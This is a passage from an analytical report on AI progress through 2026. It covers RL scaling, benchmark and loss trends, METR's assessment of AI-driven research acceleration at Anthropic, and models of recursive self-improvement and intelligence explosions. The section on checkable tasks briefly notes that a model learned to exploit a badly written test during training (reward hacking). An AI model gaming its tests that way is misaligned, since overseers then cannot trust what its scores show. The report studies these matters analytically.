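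In spring 2025, Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion about timing. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the rest of training within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

### Replies to Ord and the 2026 releases

Parts of Ord's argument rest on rough estimates. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, so he inferred the scale from its markings. The figure of 1,000,000 combines two approximate conversions, and an error in either would change it greatly. The curves also describe the methods OpenAI used in 2024 and early 2025. Laboratories have a strong incentive to improve those methods instead of running them a million times longer. The jump in the ceiling from a simple precision fix shows that easy improvements remained.

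His line is much shallower than the curve in the controlled study. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes four times as much compute, rather than 10,000 times as much. Both results can be right, because the small model was repeating the same problems and soon ran out of things to learn from them. A laboratory that keeps adding harder problems and better base models may move from one steep curve to the next, and a chart of its progress would then show a long, shallow rise. If so, the returns to RL depend as much on the supply of new problems and better base models as on compute.

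RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, as predicted. SemiAnalysis estimates that by late 2026, post-training uses far more compute than pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Ord's expectation for progress has been less accurate. He wrote that pretraining had stalled, but Cotra and Denain found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026. Progress in OpenAI's models did not slow down either. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 7 points in eight months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in 13 months.

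These gains don't show that RL scales better than Ord thought, since the base models improved at the same time. Training compute suggests the gains came more from better methods than from larger runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Ord put pretraining for the models of 2025 at about 10²⁵ operations. A laboratory that already used that much compute for RL could have increased it less than tenfold while staying below McCandlish's figure. Ord was probably right that enlarging RL runs would stop being the main source of gains, but he did not expect pretraining to start improving quickly again.

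*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller budget to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably not repeat this. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, but the lower loss of its 2026 models shows that it did return to improving its base models.

### Why gains concentrate in tasks a program can check

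RL needs a score for every rollout, and a large run produces millions of rollouts. A program can check a mathematical answer against the correct one or run a test suite on code, cheaply and with few mistakes. Judging an essay or a business plan takes a person or another model, which is more expensive and leads to more errors.

Grading errors do the most damage on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, the grader will pass 20 correct ones and 49 wrong ones. About 71% of the attempts that training rewards are then wrong, whereas an exact check would reward only the 20 correct ones.

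Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Khatri and colleagues removed such tasks from each batch, and permanently dropped a task once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. A developer therefore needs a constant supply of new tasks that its model can solve only some of the time, each with a reliable check.

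凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, along with evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Automatic checks reduce the problem of wrong rewards but don't eliminate it, because a model can learn to exploit a badly written test, as Composer did during its training.

Reinforcement learning adds more where good checks are available, as DeepSeek-R1's larger gains in mathematics than in software work suggested. Lee also found uneven results among frontier models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's two-point lead on the overall index doesn't show these differences.

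This affects how well benchmarks can measure progress. Testers prefer automatically scored tasks for the same reason developers do, so most benchmarks come from the kinds of work that RL improves fastest. An index built from them can rise quickly while a model improves much less at work that no program can grade. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and can build training environments that resemble them. If they do, each release will look like a larger improvement on the index than it is for most users.

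Gains on checkable tasks are real and extend beyond benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, even though its first scores on the two-dimensional puzzle games were low.

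## Capability and loss trends: faster progress or smaller steps

Capability growth per year equals the number of releases per year times the average gain per release, so a count of releases gives only the first factor. A developer that triples its releases per year makes faster progress only if the average gain per release stays above a third of its earlier value.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If, hypothetically, the field had released two notable models a year in the earlier period and six a year in the later one, each release would have added 3 points at first and 2.3 points later. The steps would have shrunk because the number of releases would have tripled while growth a little more than doubled.

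### The same calculation with real releases

The table below does this for actual models, using Epoch AI's scores. The first three rows follow models that set a new record on the index, and the other four follow the main releases in the release table earlier in the report. Each row shows the rise in score from the first to the last model named, divided separately by the time between them and by the number of releases after the first.

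| Series | From | To | Releases a year | Points per release | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters without reasoning | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Record-setters with reasoning | o1-mini, Sep 2024 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 14.8 |
| Record-setters with reasoning | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Claude Fable 5, Jun 2026 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Feb 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
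| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | Claude Fable 5, Jun 2026 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI | o1, Dec 2024 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 14.9 |

Reasoning models brought more frequent records and larger steps. After GPT-5, in late 2025 and early 2026, models set new records about one and a half times as often, but each step was a third smaller, so the frontier for the field as a whole kept rising at 15 points a year.

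Anthropic released models more than twice as often, but the steps shrank by only a quarter, so its yearly growth rose by a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's growth rose by less, and the rise depends on one model. If OpenAI's second row ended with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its growth would be 12 points a year, about the same as before GPT-5.

Each row is based on two uncertain scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8. Allowing for the error in both scores, Anthropic's later growth could be anywhere from about 17 to 28 points a year, which is still faster than before.

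The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where statistical assumptions set the size of a point. If a pupil's chance of outscoring you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the pupil has taken two equal steps on this type of scale, but may not have learned the same amount of mathematics in each. A point gained at 160 on the ECI may likewise be worth more or less than a point gained at 130, so a straight line on the index does not prove that progress is steady.

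### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also found that growth on a task-length measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The six-month gap between the two dates shows that such data can date a change only roughly. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

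Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures: the ECI, METR's task length on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three of them are a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, and a line that may bend once. The other five steepen over time, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

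A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff (June 2024 for the ECI) and measured its prediction error over the next six months. Then it moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test. It also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped one observation, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions.

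More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when nothing else has changed. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one point every month. If the developer releases once a year, its best public model is between 0 and 12 points behind the internal one, or 6 on average. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a point, so the public record gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch only because models are published earlier. In one version of its test, Epoch AI removes this effect with daily interpolation, drawing a straight line from each record to the next instead of holding the score flat until a new model appears. The broad conclusions were the same with and without the interpolation.

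Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of lines predicted those three best overall, with a single jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. That one bend looks more like a one-off gain than an improvement loop. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a growth rate. The study also ended in April 2026, before most of that year's releases.

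Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and these conditions differ from those in which developers have been running RL. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Still, the result fits the pattern in the RL experiments. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

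### METR's task-length trend

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He judged that progress in 2025 was faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, and noted that it had come without any very large jumps. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, a later METR update shortened the doubling time to about three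 and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Shorter doubling times allow a developer to release more often without making smaller steps. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 104 days to 58 between 2025 and 2026. A release every 104 days multiplies the horizon by 1.41 if the doubling time is 210 days, and a release every 58 days multiplies it by 1.46 if the doubling time is 106 days.

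A comment titled *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to expect the faster trend to end. The speed-up may come from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, which can happen only once. If so, it would only bring the older trend forward by less than a year. Ord made the same point about RL compute, but pretraining progress was faster in 2026, so another source of gains may have taken over.

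Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results for public models in November and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. To measure a model that can do a week's work, testers need tasks that take people longer than a week, and people who will spend that long on each one to set the baseline.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

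Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because measuring it requires no tasks. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same fixed sample of text from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As perplexities, these are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

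Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the record. The loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in less than eight months. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

The factor of seven depends partly on how the earlier years are treated, because the loss fell unevenly over them. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which equals about six months of progress at the 2026 rate. It then hardly moved until GPT-5.3, apart from GPT-4.5. The recent pace is therefore far faster than anything in the three years before it, though not necessarily faster than OpenAI's progress before GPT-4.

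Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord is worried the bend is a measurement error. The blog doubts this, though it acknowledges that OpenAI admits the sample is small. The same sample was used throughout, so the bend cannot come from the test becoming easier, but it could come from newer models, which may have trained on more code that resembles the sample.

Dating the models by release could also exaggerate the change. If the delay between finishing a base model and releasing it shrinks by four months over a year, that year's releases contain 16 months of progress, and progress looks a third faster than it was. A shorter delay may well have contributed, but it could not produce a sevenfold change. Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, and that conclusion, at least, seems safe.

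Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, plotted beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. The absolute levels are not comparable between companies, because the loss depends on how text is split into tokens and on the test sample. A single company's curve can show which of its model versions share a base. A commenter on LessWrong reads Anthropic's curve as confirmation that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, two versions of the company's largest model family, came from the same pretraining run.

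### What the loss data mean for post-training

Many people concluded in 2024 and 2025 that the gains had moved from pretraining to post-training. OpenAI's loss record in those years supports this conclusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153 while its loss barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from post-training and longer reasoning, as in the comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

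That description no longer fits 2026. OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly while pretraining took a small and shrinking share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, by SemiAnalysis' estimate. A stage's share of compute is evidently a poor guide to its share of progress. Total compute was also growing, so pretraining runs may not have shrunk, but better pretraining methods probably explain much of the improvement.

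If base models are improving seven times faster and post-training has continued, benchmark progress should have sped up sharply too, but OpenAI's did not. In a research note on 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own MCI, do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its usual reports.

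One possible explanation is that RL taught OpenAI's models to make much better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, so scores rose quickly while the loss stayed flat. If most of that gain had been made by 2026 and the base models then began to improve, their progress would have replaced the progress from RL, and the index would have continued in a straight line through both periods.

The loss record also can't show how much faster capability should be growing, because there is no reliable way to convert a drop in loss into a gain in capability. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, several times the growth on any index. But GPT-4.1, which outside observers think shares GPT-4o's base, scores 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-4.5's 137.6,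 so post-training alone may be able to produce the whole gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's objections to a loss-based limit on AI development support the same conclusion. In Lorica's summary, a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Capability could keep growing while the loss stayed flat, as happened at OpenAI for almost three years.

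### Accumulated research at OpenAI

Pachocki expects AI to help bring an avalanche of pretraining advances, perhaps in 2027. But gw argues that publicly known events explain most of the 2026 bend, which could otherwise look like the first sign of an improvement loop. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while it kept finding better methods and acquiring chips. It then used the accumulated research in the Spud model around March 2026, at almost the same time as the bend in METR's fit.

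gw also checks whether the later fall fits the calendar. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 is about five or six months, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. That leaves room for a few successively larger runs, possibly overlapping, which use up the spare computing capacity. No part of this requires AI to have made OpenAI's researchers faster.

If the backlog account is right, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as unused research and chips run out, whereas a loop should keep it falling at least as fast. The loss has not stopped falling so far. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months. If OpenAI gets there on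 that schedule and keeps going, the backlog account will become much less plausible. At present, with less than a year of data since the bend, gw's backlog account explains the record at least as well as a loop does and needs fewer assumptions.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist also looks for a cause other than AI assistance, suggesting that large-scale RL explains the speed-ups in benchmark scores at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When the ECI frontier sped up in 2024, OpenAI's models were responsible for it. They overtook everyone else's, so for a while the frontier and OpenAI's own trend were nearly the same line. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took over the frontier.

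Each company has doubled its speed only once. If AI coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should by now be moving at four times its original speed. No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

The scores in the table above support much of this. Anthropic's growth rose from 13 points a year to 22, while OpenAI's changed far less after o1 and the overall frontier stayed at 15. The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier. Growth then slowed to about 9 points a year until Sonnet 4.5 in September. The steeper trend therefore began only about nine months after Anthropic introduced reasoning. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic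 must have started reasoning training on a small scale and greatly expanded it in the second half of 2025. This is possible, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would show it.

Davidson (2026) agrees in *Updates from METR report* that part of the recent speed-up came from RL making progress easier rather than from additional research effort. He adds that this is no reason to dismiss the speed-up, because if AI labour did little to cause it, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than people had thought. That would make any later feedback loop from AI labour stronger.

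### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is the only outside organisation to have published a test of these readings against a laboratory's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free model use for the work.

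METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, Anthropic's growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

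When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A third possible reason comes from nostalgebraist's account. If other developers had already gone through their speed-up in 2024, the pooled trend would accelerate less in 2025. The factor is lower still for the public ECI frontier, at 1.2. The frontier rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by about 17 a year from there to GPT-6 Astra.

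Unreleased models account for part of METR's higher estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. When the internal models are included, a single jump no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. A shorter delay before release could not explain the 1.9 either, because the delay would have had to shrink by nearly 11 months to turn one year of research into 1.9 years of visible progress.

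However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well. If the new trend starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the better model, the ratio is 1.69. The data therefore support a real acceleration under several assumptions, but they do not show whether the trend sped up by a factor of 1.6 or 2, or whether some of the acceleration came in a single step from the larger Mythos model.

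METR also had data that bear on the cause, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. (The section "Records from inside the labs" examines AI's part in the work.) It also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025, which nostalgebraist attributes to RL. dprkay suggests hiring as a possible factor, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment name it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another researcher favors a non-AI factor that Anthropic blacked out.

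Readers cannot settle the matter from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it saw metrics on RL and on training compute in each domain. Those metrics could confirm or refute a late scale-up of RL at Anthropic. METR still gave AI most of the credit, which counts against nostalgebraist's reading, but it also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

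The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy refers to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. On nostalgebraist's account, the first condition might hold but the second would not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra, calling it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

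Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's speed, OpenAI should show a large effect too. OpenAI's ECI growth after GPT-5 was at most 1.3 times the earlier rate. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two companies may use their models differently, and Anthropic's internal models may have been ahead of anything on public indices.

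The next few internal models may help show whether the speed-up is one-off or compounding. Kaplan's post mentions an unreleased Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on the company's index. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, and notes that the jump is about as large as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this is on trend. At the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, the difference is about three months of progress.

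A single speed-up would produce a score on the existing trend line. dprkay suspects the line is steepening, with growth at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice that rate by the autumn. Over six months, growth at those two rates would differ by less than 4 points, which is smaller than the roughly 6-point width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single frontier model.

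## Models of an improvement loop with a training delay

If each model helps build the next, the improvement loop can repeat only as often as new models are ready. Even if a developer's AI came up with every good idea for the next model within a day, the developer would complete only four rounds a year if training and testing took three months. Better ideas would make each round's gain larger, but they could not speed up research until a model trained with them existed, a wait called the retraining delay.

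In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives the limit from the ratio of how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress has become. If the ratio is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. More research spending makes gains grow faster, but they can't multiply by more than the ratio in one cycle. With a ratio of 1.5, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year of six-month cycles and about fivefold in a year of three-month cycles. Extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress alone is not evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

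In the simplest models of AI that improves its own software, quality becomes infinite on a finite date, which researchers treat as the point where these models break down. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative values that put this date about 17 months away, and proves that with any fixed training delay, however short, quality stays finite. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the number of completed doublings of quality itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run, so a developer that had completed 10 doublings would complete its 20th about half a year later.

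In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gets the same result for loops that advance in steps. Quality can become infinite in a finite time only if each round is shorter than the last and the lengths shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because some minimum time has to pass before any improvement takes effect. He expects growth to settle at a steady rate once rounds reach that minimum, though the rate could be many times today's.

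### Why retraining costs one extra doubling

In a March 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow a loop in which AI already did all AI research. "Software" here means everything that improves AI except more chips. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware. Davidson estimates that software must double about five times, a 32-fold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles. He puts the plausible range at two to more than ten doublings. It takes several doublings because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

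Retraining adds a step to each cycle. Suppose research takes nine months, training takes three, and five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time. The cycle then shrinks from 12 months to 7.5, because training still takes three. To reach six months, the developer must also halve the training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a smarter one. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after a single software doubling, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the scenarios with the fastest acceleration by the largest proportion.

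The result depends on Davidson's assumptions that research and training are consecutive and that a smaller training job can use the same number of chips efficiently, since otherwise half the computation would take more than half the time. Most importantly, the result also depends on developers shortening their runs as progress speeds up.

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months, and that limit would probably shrink if progress sped up. A longer run uses more computation but commits the developer to older algorithms and chips. For a fixed launch date, the best length is about 1.44 times the period in which better algorithms and chips together double the effective computation a dollar buys. At the rates Epoch AI uses (3-fold a year from algorithms and 1.35-fold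 from hardware), that period is six months and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, the best length would be about six weeks.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later added the extra doubling to a larger simulation, which put the chance that AI-run research would fit at least three years of progress into one at 57% with retraining and 56% without. The extra doubling mattered so little partly because the simulation's median values imply about 20 doublings before the pace doubles, four times Davidson's rough figure. Neither figure is secure, because the empirical work behind such estimates has used flawed data and models, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

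### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's second calculation in the Forethought analysis gives much longer delays. It starts just after a developer has trained the first AI that can do all AI research, when software quality is doubling roughly every month, about ten times faster than in 2025. In one version, the developer uses all of its computing power to find better algorithms, and each improvement takes effect at once. In the other, it uses half for research and half for continuous retraining. The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite, which only marks the end of the acceleration.

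| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long after a 100-day first run and about twice as long after a 30-day one. The length of the first run matters because new training adds to what the AI has already had, so a few weeks of better training make little difference to a model already trained for 100 days. In Davidson's figures, total training, adjusted for better algorithms, rises to only 1.6 times its starting value in the first 60 days, then reaches 13 times by day 200.

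The two calculations differ because they assume different lengths for training runs at the point when software is improving ten times faster. In the five-to-six argument, the runs are already short by then because developers have shortened them gradually as AI took over more research. The spreadsheet starts with a 100-day run, as if full automation had arrived suddenly. A developer that had followed the six-week rule above would start much closer to the 30-day column. Davidson concludes that the whole process is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or other improvements bypass retraining.

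### Post-training as a way round the delay

Post-training is the most obvious such bypass. Davidson leaves its gains out of both calculations, though he notes that they could allow very fast progress without training from scratch. His no-retraining spreadsheet suits improvements such as better prompting and perhaps fine-tuning. A developer that gets most of its gains from these sources would be closer to the 5 months in the table than to the 16.

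How long that could last depends on how much more one base model can improve. Davidson and Houlden warn that returns to post-training may diminish strongly while the base stays the same. Ord makes a similar point about the fastest loop, in which an agent repeatedly redesigns the software it runs in. Each round might take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model never changes.

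This example shows how the frequency of new base models interacts with the frequency of post-training. Suppose a developer renews its base model every January and runs a round of post-training every two months. Each new base model adds 16 points to the score that post-training can eventually reach, and each round closes half of the remaining gap to that score. The year's six rounds add 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points, and the next base model opens a new gap. Now suppose AI assistance cuts a round to one month but does not affect the base models.

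| Months since the new base | Total gain, rounds every two months | Total gain, rounds every month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 15 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 16.0 |

The developer now releases 12 versions a year instead of six. Users get most of the improvement months earlier, but the total improvement over the year barely changes.

If each round of post-training closes a tenth of the gap instead of half, more frequent rounds help more, but only for a time. With six rounds a year, the developer's models stay well below what their bases allow and improve by 16 points a year in the long run, as fast as the ceiling rises. Switching to monthly rounds would raise the next year's gain to 24.5 points. The gain would then fall to 18.4 points in the second year and 16.7 in the third, as the models got closer to what their bases allow. Someone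 who saw only the first year might mistake the speedup of about half for a self-sustaining loop.

Better methods can also raise the ceiling, as a simple change in numerical precision did in the controlled study of RL compute. If every round in the example raised the ceiling by one point, the long-run gain would be 22 points a year with six rounds and 28 with twelve. A fast post-training loop can therefore produce lasting acceleration, but only if it keeps producing new methods.

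Real gains appear to shrink. On the version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses, about 70% of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with o1, although o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1. But if outside observers are right about how long OpenAI kept using GPT-4o's base, developers can keep improving models built on one base for more than a year.

### Limited compute for experiments

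All these calculations assume that abundant AI labour turns into better software, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, they would compete for the same chips.

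The main question is whether more thought can replace some of the testing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out both positions. Researchers with more time could design experiments more carefully, choose them better and run them at small scale. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a large, expensive test. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

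Davidson and Houlden take a middle position, in which labour and compute contribute equally. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. In their formula, the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by 5.5, or 15 combined. Their simulation uses a more cautious median of 8. They also judge experiments to be much less of a bottleneck for post-training than for pretraining. That is harder to accept now than it was in 2025, because SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL use more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power.

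Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would add less than they have in the past, and forecasts based on past progress would predict gains that are too fast. Davidson wrote in September 2026 that this could plausibly block a software-only explosion. By November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he thought the effect was probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only modestly in that time. In his made-up example, a threefold gain in efficiency shrinks to 2.5-fold once he removes the extra compute. Companies have not published the figures needed to settle the question.

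Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, and that this figure is rising. Chips do become more plentiful, because better models earn money that pays for them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this economic feedback and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, explosive growth takes up to six years, much longer than any release interval.

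### Data and environments

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that laboratories train many skills into their models one at a time, using RL environments that a supply chain of companies builds for tasks such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. If every new skill needs its own environment, the loop can go no faster than people can build environments, and a shorter training run would not help a developer that was waiting for new ones.

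Davidson answers the wider data objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because software progress means getting the same capability from less data, and researchers can reuse one data set in many experiments. Quality is a more serious problem. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and software that people have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and compute.

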